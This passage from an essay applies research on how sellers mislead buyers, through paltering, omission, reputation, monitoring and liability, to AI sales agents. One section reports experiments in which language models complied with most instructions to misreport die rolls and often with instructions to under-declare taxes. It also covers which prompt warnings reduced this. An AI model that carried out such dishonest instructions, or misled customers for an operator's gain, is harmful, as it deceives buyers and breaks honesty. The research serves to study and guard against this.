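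The wording of the question also matters. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three kinds of question. The Lisbon traveller could presume a problem ("How much extra will my suitcase cost?"), presume there is none ("The suitcase is included, isn't it?") or ask in general terms ("What can you tell me about this fare?"). In face-to-face job recruitment meetings, questions that presumed a problem drew out more unflattering information than either of the others. People inferred that the questioner was assertive and knew the subject. This made them more truthful, which suggests that they were partly worried about getting caught, not only troubled by conscience. However, people thought less of the questioner when such questions concerned uncommon behaviour.

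### Why people prefer to mislead with the truth

A seller who palters, misleading a buyer with true statements, can answer a direct question and still feel fairly honest. Rogers and colleagues asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how they misled people. Of these, 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, 57% reported misleading by omission that often, and 21% reported making false statements that often. About a third considered themselves honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

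These are executives' own accounts of their conduct, so Rogers and colleagues also ran an experiment in which misleading a buyer raised the chance of a bonus. They asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of selling the car and earning a real $1 bonus. Half could instead lie and say the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. The others could palter by replying that it drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather, for a 60% chance.

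The lie increased the expected bonus by 50 cents and the palter by only 30 cents, but 71% of those offered the palter took it, against 55% of those offered the lie. If participants had thought the two equally wrong, a larger share should have taken the lie. They rated the lie as much less ethical, and the difference in ratings statistically accounted for the difference in behaviour. Because the buyer was imaginary, the percentages are weak evidence of how often real sellers palter, but the comparison between the two groups is informative.

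Paltering deceives people about as well as lying. In another experiment, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell a plot of land that would be worth far more as a commercial site than as a residential one. The researchers had trained the buyers, all of whom planned commercial development. When asked about their plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered by replying that they had only ever developed residential property. Sellers who heard the truth would accept no less than $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Only 8% of sellers who heard the palter realised that the buyer planned a commercial development.

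Palterers judge themselves much less harshly than the people they mislead judge them. Rogers and colleagues had pairs negotiate over the same land online and instructed some buyers to palter. On a seven-point scale, these buyers rated their own honesty 5.0 on average, but the sellers rated it 2.8 after learning the truth. Of the buyers instructed to answer accurately and directly, 20% paltered anyway. The money may have tempted them, or they may not have seen paltering as a violation of the instruction.

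Paltering also caused more negotiations to end without a deal (15% compared with 2%). Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more than the others when they reached an agreement. Counting failed negotiations, the two groups earned almost exactly the same amount.

These findings help explain why misselling is common in the market even though conscience can be strong in the laboratory. Conscience restrains false statements more than omissions or paltering, and a seller who knows the product can usually mislead a buyer without lying. For example, an Indian insurance agent can recommend whole life insurance and never mention term insurance without saying anything false.

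### Learning the commission first

A seller who believes a bad recommendation is good feels no guilt about it. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen varied when advisers learned which product would earn them a commission. Advisers who found out before judging the products gave more biased advice than those who found out afterwards.

This is probably because an honest opinion is hard to forget. A seller who has already concluded that Fare B suits the Lisbon traveller has to go against that opinion to recommend Fare A. If the seller instead knows from the start that Fare A pays three times as much commission, they can decide that price matters most, treat the tight connection as a detail and recommend Fare A in good conscience. This could be how commission shaped the beliefs of the Canadian advisers who put their own savings into expensive funds. A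 seller's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that their advice is good.

The order should be easy to control in an AI seller. An operator could have one model choose a fare without any information about commission, then have a second model write the reply. But the order may not affect a model, because the explanation for its effect on people depends on their wish to think well of themselves.

### Getting a machine to do it

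People can also spare their consciences by having someone else do the cheating. In 13 experiments, most of which used the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines make this easier. In the first, 597 people each saw ten rolls on a screen and could earn one to six cents per roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a simple program report for them and controlled it in one of three ways.

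| How the participant controlled the reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with a rule, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they only had to express an interest in profit, and the program worked out how to cheat. A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

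The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as a cheater. But the main results also held when they compared the amounts reported, so the scoring can't fully explain the difference.

An operator's controls over an AI seller resemble the ones in this experiment. The experiment suggests that many managers who would never write "hide the suitcase charge" in a prompt might happily write "increase bookings" or train a model on successful sales conversations. Something similar may have happened with ride-hailing software, a real case that Köbis and colleagues mention. Algorithms set to maximise profit urged drivers to relocate to create artificial shortages and push up fares.

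The later experiments tested whether agents would follow instructions to cheat. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language telling a human agent and an AI agent how to report die rolls. Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to 975 people and to language models. The human agents earned more if they followed the instructions, but about half of them refused when told to cheat as much as possible. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

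People did not ask the machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked other people to. But the machine and human agents behaved differently, and this result did not change when each kind of agent received the instructions meant for the other.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, the AI agents complied fully in 61% of cases and the human agents in 26%. But the same share of each, 35%, defied the instruction completely and declared everything. The other 39% of human agents complied in part by declaring some of the income, much like the die-rollers who claimed a five. The AI agents did this in only 4% of cases, and tended either to obey fully or to refuse.

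Adding a warning to the prompt often helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity did much less than a sentence forbidding the agent to misreport die rolls "under any circumstances". The ban worked best at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, putting it there was the only one of six approaches that stopped the three newer models from usually complying with dishonest requests. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to all six.

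All four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so these percentages don't show how often a current model would comply. The tasks also involved only cents and had no customer to persuade. The findings about the people giving instructions should stay relevant longer, because they don't depend on any particular model. In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

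### Two predictions for AI sellers

Researchers who emphasise conscience can draw opposite conclusions about AI. One is that AI sellers will mislead customers more than human sellers do, because AI has no conscience to restrain it. In an ordinary sales force, a plan to mislead customers needs a manager willing to ask for it and salespeople willing to carry it out. A vague goal makes it easier for the manager to ask, and a compliant model removes the need for willing salespeople. The refusals in Köbis and colleagues' experiments came from people who lost money by refusing. An operator that replaces its staff with a model loses that resistance and may not notice.

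Salespeople also differ from one another. If a travel agency tells a hundred of them not to mention baggage charges, some will mention them anyway and one may complain to a regulator. An AI model that follows the instruction will probably do so with nearly every customer.

The opposite prediction is that honesty instilled by training can be steadier than a salesperson's. A salesperson may become less honest at the end of a bad month, when the rent is due and one more sale would earn a bonus. An AI seller doesn't get tired, has no rent to pay, and has no income of its own to protect by persuading itself that the expensive fare is better. If its developer has trained it to mention the suitcase charge, it should tell the fortieth customer of the day as reliably as the first.

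Developers can also test this honesty in ways that an employer can't test a person's conscience. They can run the same conversation a thousand times and count how often the model leaves out the charge. A human applicant given the same test would soon guess its purpose, and Abeler and colleagues' results suggest that people behave better when someone can check. The advantage is real only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Outsiders benefit only if the operator lets them run the tests or publishes the results.

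The experiments give the second prediction some support. When people asked for honest tax declarations, the AI agents made them in 94% of cases and the human agents in 90%. The models were also less willing to cheat on tax than on die rolls. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion involves well-known ethical norms, so training may have given these models some resistance to familiar kinds of wrongdoing. Hiding a baggage charge is less familiar, and it is unclear whether the models would resist that too.

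On this evidence, the AI agents followed instructions more closely than people did, whether the instructions called for honesty or dishonesty. That would make an AI seller's honesty depend heavily on its operator. The same model could give better advice than a human seller on one travel site and worse advice on another. The second prediction therefore requires training that keeps the model honest even when an operator asks it to be dishonest, or asks only for more bookings and honesty would reduce them.

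Much also depends on what developers train a model to count as dishonest. People palter, or mislead with true statements, partly because they judge themselves by whether each sentence is true. A developer who penalises only false statements would train a model to the same standard. That AI seller would probably rarely tell the Lisbon traveller that the suitcase is included, but it might often palter about the charge.

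## The view that repeat business and reputation keep sellers honest

Even a seller with no conscience may be honest with a buyer who is likely to come back. A disappointed customer can go elsewhere and warn other people, so lying to win one sale may lose the seller several later ones. Economists who emphasise this treat R, the future business lost, as the most important term in the seller's trade-off.

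### When honesty pays

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what repeat business could achieve on its own. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they discover it afterwards and tell everyone else at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them.

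Such a firm weighs one extra profit now against a stream of profits later. It stays honest when

one-time gain from cheating < honest profit per sale × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar of profit from the next sale. It is less than 1 because the money comes later and the next sale may never happen. The right-hand side adds up the profit from all future sales. Klein and Leffler make the same comparison using an interest rate and also allow a cheating firm to expand its output.

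In the Lisbon booking, the site earns $30 if it honestly recommends Fare B and $90 if it sells Fare A by hiding the suitcase charge, so it gains $60 by cheating. Suppose the traveller books once a year, has an 80% chance of returning after an honest booking, and never returns after being cheated. If the site values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, δ is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and the future bookings are worth $30 × 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or $95. Honesty is more profitable here because $95 exceeds the $60 gain from cheating, but a change in any of several conditions would reverse this.

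| Situation | δ | Gain from cheating | Future profit lost | More profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books every year, 80% likely to return | 0.76 | $60 | $95 | Honesty |
| Books every year, 50% likely to return | 0.475 | $60 | $27 | Cheating |
| Books every five years, 80% likely to return | 0.62 | $60 | $49 | Cheating |
| Books every year, 80% likely to return, but Fare B pays only $10 | 0.76 | $80 | $32 | Cheating |

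Word of mouth can restore the incentive to be honest. If the traveller who is 50% likely to return also persuaded two equally valuable customers to leave, the site would lose about $81, enough to make honesty more profitable again.

The case where Fare B pays only $10 illustrates Klein and Leffler's main result. If competition pushes the price of a high-quality product down to what it costs to make, a firm earns no future profit by staying honest, so it will cheat. Buyers who want quality have to pay more than cost, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to protection money. Firms compete for these profits by spending on things that would become worthless if customers left, such as a logo, a luxurious shop or advertising. Buyers can treat this spending as a sign that the firm has something to lose.

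### A known last sale

Suppose the travel site announces that it will close at the end of December. In December it has no later business to protect, so it hides the suitcase charge. Travellers expect this and won't trust its December recommendations, however honest it was in November. The site therefore has nothing to protect in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Klein and Leffler conclude that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no price is high enough to keep it honest.

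Reputation can still work if buyers know that a firm will close but not when, although the firm will cheat its last customers. A planned exit is most profitable when only the seller knows the date, because buyers still trust the seller at the end.

### Whether buyers punish liars

The theory assumes that people stop dealing with a seller who has deceived them. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) tested this in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, with 220 business students who bargained in pairs by computer. In each of four rounds, one student offered the other a share of a sum between $13 and $47. If the other refused, the first student got nothing and the second got a few dollars. Many recipients didn't know the sum, so their partners could pretend it was small. The students making offers used deception in 60 of 440 opportunities, including 48 outright lies.

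After two rounds, the researchers told some students how much money their partners had really had. In the third round, students who now knew their partners had deceived them accepted 36% of offers, while deceived students who hadn't found out accepted 79%. The offers did not differ significantly in generosity. Refusing cost the students money. Those who learned of the deception earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for those who didn't. One group had only 11 pairs and the other 14, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if people will give up money to punish a liar, a traveller who can switch to an equally good site for free should be at least as willing to leave.

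The experiment is much weaker evidence that the prospect of punishment deters lying. The students expected only two rounds, and the researchers announced the other two as a surprise, so those who lied at the start had no reason to think they would face a partner who knew they had lied. Liars who were found out did not clearly behave better afterwards either. They did not raise their offers significantly more than undiscovered liars did, and they did not apologise much.

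### One-time and returning customers

A more direct test compares how sellers treat likely regulars and strangers. Schneider (2012) sent undercover customers to car repair garages with a test vehicle. They posed either as one-time customers or as possible repeat customers. Garages often recommended unnecessary repairs or missed necessary ones, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results.

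This doesn't fit the theory well, but incompetence could explain it. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) note in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* that Schneider couldn't rule it out. A mechanic who can't find a fault will miss it in a regular customer's car too. Car repair is also partly a credence good, so a garage risks little future business by cheating a regular customer.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (2013) describes 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens. Balafoutas and three colleagues chose taxis because almost any driver can find a good route. Some passengers only named their destination in Greek, while others added, in Greek or English, that they didn't know the city. Drivers took newcomers speaking either language on detours about twice as long as those for apparent locals. They overcharged about 20% of the English speakers and around 5% of the Greek speakers, who presumably knew the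 national fare rules.

Repeat business probably explains little of this difference. Athens had about 14,000 taxis, so even a resident was unlikely to get the same driver again. The passengers differed in how easily they could notice cheating. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, which is hard to explain by the hope of future fares. This suggests that conscience or fear of a complaint also mattered.

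Repeat business can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that in California's vehicle emission inspections, drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A station that wants regular customers therefore has a reason to pass cars that should fail, which pleases the customers but exposes other people to the pollution. The Indian insurance agents who agreed with customers' mistaken beliefs had a similar incentive, but in that case the customers themselves were harmed.

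### What ratings reveal

Online ratings should help where each customer buys too rarely to keep a seller honest on their own. A traveller who books once in five years can still warn thousands of others, but customers can rate only what they notice.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, investigated whether ratings are informative when customers can't judge the service. They loosened the memory modules in working laptops and sent undercover customers to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. A technician could find the problem almost immediately and fix it without new parts. All 58 shops fixed it. Shops with average ratings below the median charged €59.52 on average, compared with €43.48 at shops above it. The difference was barely statistically significant, but an earlier round in five other cities had also linked bad ratings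 with higher prices.

In that earlier round, some customers suggested a more serious fault than the real one, or named a high price limit. Poorly rated shops took particular advantage of these customers, which suggests that the shops weren't simply expensive. The ratings seem to have reflected dishonesty that few customers could have detected.

In a study by Kerschbamer and colleagues, two assistants analysed about 3,000 reviews of repair shops. They found that star ratings depended heavily on whether the shop was friendly and whether the repair worked, and less overall on comments about price. The researchers suggest that honest people may also tend to be more agreeable, so customers who reward friendliness end up rewarding honesty by accident. Ratings would then help customers find honest shops, but that wouldn't mean ratings had made any shop honest.

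Fake reviews can reverse the relationship between reviews and prices. The review site Yelp uses software to identify reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended only 23% of those for the Berlin shops. Shops with more positive recommended reviews tended to charge less, while shops with more positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend tended to charge more, as one would expect if some overcharging shops were writing their own positive reviews. A customer who counted every five-star review equally could therefore have chosen a worse shop.

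Ratings on the auction site eBay were less informative about hidden quality. For *Price, Quality and Reputation* (2005), Jin and Kato watched auctions of baseball cards for seven months in 2001, then bought cards and had professionals grade them. Buyers paid 33% to 51% more when sellers claimed their cards were high quality. But these sellers were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing, and their genuine cards were no better than those from sellers who made modest claims or none.

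Highly rated sellers were less likely to make bold claims or commit fraud. However, their genuine cards were no better than anyone else's, and feedback rarely mentioned a card's condition. Ratings therefore helped buyers avoid sellers who might never deliver, but not find better cards. Buyers who followed Klein and Leffler's reasoning and took a high price as a sign of quality would have done even worse, because sellers who made empty claims were getting the high prices.

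### New names and planned exits

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating couldn't start again in the same business under another name, but sellers on eBay could. Jin and Kato encountered two sellers who deliberately built up good ratings, took payment for a series of items they never delivered, received more than 20 complaints and abandoned their accounts. Those complaints couldn't warn anyone who later dealt with the same people under new names. Two cases can't show how common this was, but they show that sellers can build up a good rating to prepare for fraud.

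Good ratings were also cheap to acquire. eBay counted feedback on a member's purchases as well as sales, so a dishonest seller could buy many cheap items, collect praise for paying promptly and then sell expensive cards. If a seller can build a convincing new identity for $50, losing the old one costs about $50, however long the seller plans to stay in business. The seller can cheat many buyers before abandoning the old identity.

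### Predictions for AI sellers

Reputation can still matter when an AI seller has no career to protect and may not remember a customer from one conversation to the next, because the buyer can remember the operator, and the operator loses the bookings. A large travel company that expects to be in business in ten years has more reason to care about R than someone who sets up a website to collect affiliate fees for one summer. If both use the same model, this view predicts more misleading sales on the affiliate website.

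Using AI could bring the sales force's interests closer to the firm's. A salesperson who plans to resign next month may cheat customers whom the employer hopes to keep. An AI seller lacks this incentive because it won't resign. But an operator that judges versions of its AI seller by this month's bookings is in effect selecting for immediate sales, regardless of whether customers return.

A longer test can change which version wins. In the earlier example, the version that mentions the baggage charge gets 3,000 bookings from 100,000 conversations, and the one that hides it gets 3,300. Suppose half the customers in the first group book again each year, but only 40% in the second group do, because some of them discover the charge at the airport. After two years, the misleading version still leads, with 4,620 total bookings to 4,500. After three, the honest version leads, with 5,250 to 5,148.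 At $90 a booking, the honest version has by then earned the operator $9,180 more, but few companies would run a test that long.

Even a three-year test would catch only what customers find out. Travellers may never learn that the site left out a cheaper flight, and would then be just as likely to return. Repeat business should therefore reduce hidden charges and false claims about delivery more than it reduces biased recommendations.

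AI could also weaken the connection between friendliness and honesty that may have made the Berlin ratings useful. A developer can train a model to be charming without making it more honest, so customers may give five stars to a friendly AI seller that overcharges them. If training rewards sales, a model may also learn to cheat the customers who seem least likely to notice, as the Athens taxi drivers did. A buyer who types "I've never booked a flight before" reveals their inexperience, just as a passenger does by showing that they don't know the city.

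Reputation also depends on buyers knowing whom to blame. An operator can rename its agent or replace the model overnight, after which old reviews describe a seller that no longer exists. And if customers blame "AI" rather than a particular company for bad advice, each operator bears only a small part of the damage it does. Klein and Leffler note that quality falls for this reason when buyers can't tell firms apart. An operator's agent should therefore be more honest if it always sells under the operator's own well-known name than if it sells under several disposable names.

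## The view that monitoring and liability keep sellers honest

A seller with no conscience and no regular customers may still tell the truth if a lie is likely to be caught and punished. Researchers who emphasise this treat p, the chance of being caught, and F, the penalty, as the most important terms in the seller's trade-off. Monitoring raises p, and liability raises F by making the seller pay for the harm a bad sale does.

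The formula multiplies the chance of being caught by the penalty, so raising one can make up for lowering the other. When the penalty for hiding the suitcase charge was $500, the seller broke even at a 3.4% chance of being caught. Doubling the penalty to $1,000 would halve the break-even chance to 1.7%. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that rare checks and heavy punishment can therefore deter crime cheaply.

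### Supervising the work or paying for results

Anderson and Oliver (1987) distinguished two ways of running a sales force. Under outcome control, managers mostly leave salespeople alone and pay them for what they sell. Under behaviour control, managers watch how salespeople work, give them more direction and rely more on salary. In *Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems*, Oliver and Anderson (1995) say the two systems differ in what counts as good selling. Managers who use outcome control judge salespeople by revenue alone, while those who use behaviour control also consider how they made the sale.

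If a travel agent sells Fare A to the Lisbon traveller without mentioning the suitcase charge, a manager using outcome control sees a booking worth $90. A manager using behaviour control might listen to the call and notice the omission.

Robertson and Anderson (1993), in *Control System and Task Environment Effects on Ethical Judgment*, gave 446 industrial salespeople 14 scenarios involving an ethical conflict. They used projective questioning, which usually means asking what someone else would do, so that people have less reason to give a flattering answer. Salespeople under closer supervision recommended more ethical behaviour than those whose firms judged them mainly on results. Those who thought their market was competitive recommended less ethical behaviour. The split between salary and commission made no difference.

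The last result counts against the view that pay determines behaviour. However, steering depends on the difference in commission between products, and a salesperson who earns mostly commission may earn the same rate on everything. The study also measured what salespeople thought appropriate, which may differ from what they do, and firms that supervise closely may attract more scrupulous people. *Field Sales Management Control Systems*, a conference abstract, similarly reports that salespeople behaved less ethically when managers relied on performance figures and more ethically when managers monitored them, but this is also only a correlation.

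### What employees do when someone checks

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, 2002) gives better evidence of cause and effect, from an experiment at an American telemarketing company. Employees phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit organisation and could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company checked by calling some of the donors back. For the experiment, it varied how often it appeared to catch false reports.

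Many callers invented more pledges when getting caught seemed less likely, as the seller's trade-off predicts. But a substantial share did not change their behavior. Callers who thought the company treated them well were less likely to take advantage of weaker checks.

This finding is partly why some researchers worry about monitoring. A company that checks everyone may offend employees who would have been honest anyway, and they may then feel less obliged to it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, which puts the number of employees in the study at 768, presents this as a dilemma for managers. The experiment shows that goodwill can restrain people when checks are weak, but it doesn't show that stronger checks destroy goodwill.

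Monitoring seems to have done little damage of that kind in American restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. In one common trick, a waiter pockets a customer's cash and cancels the sale on the restaurant's computer. The software sent managers a weekly report of cases too blatant for the waiter to explain away. Each restaurant got the software when the supplier's installation team reached its area, so the timing had little to do with how much its waiters stole.

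The theft the software could identify averaged $108 a week per restaurant, and monitoring cut it by $24, or 22%. Revenue rose much more, by about $2,975 a week, or 7%. The waiters depended on tips, so they may have worked harder at selling to replace the money they no longer stole. Some of the increase could also be sales they had previously hidden. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests customers did not mind the extra selling.

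Most of the improvement came from waiters who already worked there. Those with a history of theft were more likely to leave, but rarely in the two weeks after a report, so managers probably weren't dismissing many of them. Pierce and colleagues connect this with an older observation that few firms follow Becker's advice to combine light monitoring with heavy punishment. Apparently even mild consequences can change behaviour when employees know they are being monitored.

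The waiters stole mainly from their employers, who had a strong reason to stop them. A firm that profits from misselling has much less reason to look for it, and its sales managers may listen to calls only to check that staff are pushing hard enough. Supervision by an employer protects buyers only if the employer loses something when buyers are misled.

### Cheating where nobody checks

People under observation can switch to misconduct that the observer doesn't measure. Pierce and colleagues cite two studies of corruption in which this happened. Olken (2007) found that audits of village road projects in Indonesia reduced the amount of missing money, but that more jobs on the projects went to relatives of the people in charge. Yang (2008) found that when the Philippines tightened customs inspections, importers turned to another way of avoiding duty.

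But monitored workers do not always compensate by doing worse at what is not monitored. Duflo and colleagues (2012) monitored teachers' attendance and found no sign that the teachers worked less hard in class as a result. The waiters in Pierce and colleagues' study shifted their effort to selling food and drink, which their employers wanted.

The difference probably depends on what else the seller can profit from. A waiter who stops stealing can earn tips by giving better service. Many of the Indian insurance agents who had to disclose their commission on one kind of policy switched to another that paid well and required no disclosure. If a travel site checks its agents' calls only for false statements, an agent can still earn the commission on Fare A by leaving out the suitcase charge. The check would then reduce lies and increase omissions, and the site's figures would show an improvement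 because they count only lies.

### Advisers who are caught

Financial advisers in the United States have public disciplinary records, so employers and customers can find out who has misled people before. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow the whole profession from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Around a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

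About half of financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs afterward, and larger payouts to customers make dismissal more likely. But in the 2016 version of their study, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. If half keep their jobs and 44% of the rest return, roughly 72% are still advising people a year later.

Advisers who return spend longer out of work and move to less reputable firms, where they earn about 10% less. These firms employ more advisers with records and are less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence, so an adviser who intends to mislead customers again has good reason to join one. In terms of the seller's trade-off, the first firm imposes a large F, but being rehired elsewhere offsets part of it.

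Many customers don't know that the public records exist or how to read them, so such firms can survive. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties where people were older, wealthier and less educated. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who won't check, while others attract careful customers with a clean record.

Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even when compared with colleagues at the same firm, so removing them could prevent a lot of harm. Removing offenders would probably have helped less in the restaurants, where many waiters each stole a little and the same people behaved better once the software was installed. The findings may differ because the adviser records cover more serious misconduct. The median settlement with an adviser's customer was $40,000,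 and minor misselling that no customer complained about would not appear in the records.

### A game with three ways to cheat

Laws can require a seller to show buyers what they bought or to make sure it works. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compares these rules using a game in which an expert seller knows what the buyer needs but the buyer does not.

The buyer has either a large problem or a small one, with equal probability. The expert first posts a price for a large treatment and a price for a small one, each a whole number from 1 to 11. The buyer sees both prices and decides whether to enter. If the buyer stays out, the buyer and the expert each get 1.6 points. If the buyer enters, the expert learns the size of the problem, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two prices.

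The large treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. The small treatment costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing, but the buyer pays in both cases.

An expert can cheat by undertreating (giving the small treatment for a large problem), overtreating (giving the large treatment for a small problem) or overcharging (giving the small treatment and charging for the large one). The buyer always learns whether the problem is solved, but a buyer who paid the large price for a treatment that worked may not know whether the small treatment would have been enough.

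An honest expert spends an average of 4 points to produce something worth 10, so an honest trade creates an average of 6 points for the two players to share. If the buyer stays out, they have only 3.2 points between them.

**No rule.** A self-interested expert always gives the small treatment, because it is cheaper, and always charges the large price, P. This solves the buyer's problem only half the time, so

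buyer's average payoff = 0.5 × 10 − P = 5 − P

The buyer needs at least 1.6 to enter, so P can be at most 3. At that price the expert earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 it gets from not trading. The expert therefore asks for more than 3, so the buyer stays out and the market collapses.

**Verifiable treatment.** If the buyer can see which treatment they received, the expert has to charge the price for that treatment and cannot overcharge. A self-interested expert provides whichever treatment has the larger profit margin, and the buyer can work out which that is from the posted prices. The large treatment costs 4 more to provide, so the margins are equal only if its price is also 4 higher.

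| Gap between the two prices | What the expert does | Highest prices the buyer will accept | Expert's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | Always gives the small treatment | 3 for the small treatment | 1 |
| More than 4 | Always gives the large treatment | 8 for the large treatment | 2 |
| Exactly 4 | Gains nothing by cheating, so gives the right one | 6 for the small and 10 for the large | 4 |

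The expert does best with prices of 6 and 10. The buyer then pays 8 on average and keeps 2, which is better than staying out. This solution holds only if the expert is honest when there is nothing to gain by cheating.

Under liability, the expert must solve the problem and so cannot undertreat. The expert gives the cheapest treatment that works, which costs 4 on average, and always charges P, the price for a large problem. The buyer receives 10 − P and will pay up to 8, so the expert again earns 4 and the buyer 2. The expert overcharges every buyer with a small problem, but solves every problem and provides no unnecessary treatment.

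In theory, then, either rule is enough to rescue the market, and using both adds nothing.

### How people played it

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play versions of the game for real money over 16 rounds. In the basic versions, buyers met experts at random and could not recognise them again.

| Rule | Buyers predicted to enter | Buyers who entered | Large problems undertreated | Small treatments charged at the large price | Share of possible gains achieved |
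|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiable treatment | 100% | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 100% | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicted, but making the treatment verifiable had no measurable effect. With no rule, people did better than predicted, partly because some experts were honest even though it cost them money. Over the 16 rounds, 27% of the experts gave every buyer the right treatment, while 29% always gave the small treatment and charged for the large one.

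Buyers trusted sellers too much. Without liability, they earned about 1 point a round on average, but would have earned 1.6 by staying out. They learned slowly. In the next round, 57% of buyers whose problem had just been solved entered again, compared with 32% of those who had just been undertreated.

Verifiable treatment failed because experts almost never chose the prices that would have kept them honest. Those prices had to be exactly 4 apart, and only about 4% of posted pairs were. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which earns the expert 4 on the small treatment and only 2 on the large one, giving the expert a reason to undertreat. Buyers who looked at the prices rather than the margins missed this, because the pair looks fair in that an honest expert and a buyer would each make 3 on average.

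Some experts overtreated buyers even when the price gap left them no profit from doing so. At prices of 4 and 8, an expert earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a small problem keeps 6 after the small treatment and only 2 after the large one. Experts still gave these buyers the large treatment in 38% of cases. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some experts disliked earning less than the buyer and were willing to waste a treatment to prevent it. If so, a rule that only removes the profit from cheating may not be enough, because some people will cheat for other reasons.

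In other versions, buyers could recognise experts they had dealt with before. With no other rule in place, this raised the share of buyers who entered from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. It did not reduce undertreatment, so buyers became more trusting without getting better treatment. Buyers could draw only on their own experience, so public ratings might have had a larger effect.

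Buyers paid more with liability, an average of 7.8 points compared with 7.1 without any rule, but they got far more for their money. When buyers could also choose between experts, the average price under liability fell to 5.4 points. Competition without liability also lowered prices, but experts still undertreated most of the buyers with large problems.

### Guarantees and proof

Liability is perfect in the game because the software prevents an expert from leaving a problem unsolved. In a real market, someone has to complain, show that the seller is at fault and collect the money.

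An online marketplace can do part of this for the buyer. eBay introduced a guarantee that refunds buyers whose item doesn't arrive or match its description, and eBay can recover the money from the seller. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) examines sales before and after the change. Sellers provided better quality, and poor sellers became more likely to leave. The paper estimates that the guarantee raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 2.9%.

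Buyers also became less willing to pay extra for items from sellers with eBay's badge for good service, because they could rely partly on eBay's refund guarantee instead of the seller's reputation. The guarantee helped even buyers who knew nothing about the seller.

Guarantees of this kind work best when a third party can check the complaint. It is easy to establish that a parcel is missing or that a fare did not include a suitcase. A traveller who was never told about a better flight has nothing to send back and may not know there is anything to complain about. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of a patient who knows a medical treatment failed but may be unable to prove to a court that they are still in pain.

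The result can also depend on what the buyer does. If the Lisbon traveller misses the connection in London, the site may have sold an unsuitable fare, or the traveller may have stopped for lunch. Making the site pay in every case would give travellers less reason to hurry.

A regulator that examines thousands of sales together can sometimes prove what individual buyers cannot, as in the British review of private pensions. But such reviews take years, and by then a salesperson may have spent the commission and moved to another firm.

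Liability can also encourage sellers to do more than the customer needs. The experts in the game always know what is wrong, but a doctor often has to guess. A doctor who can be sued for doing too little has a reason to do more than the patient needs. Dulleck and colleagues offer this as one explanation for overtreatment in medicine. Similarly, a travel adviser who is liable only for missed connections might recommend expensive nonstop flights to people who would happily have risked a connection.

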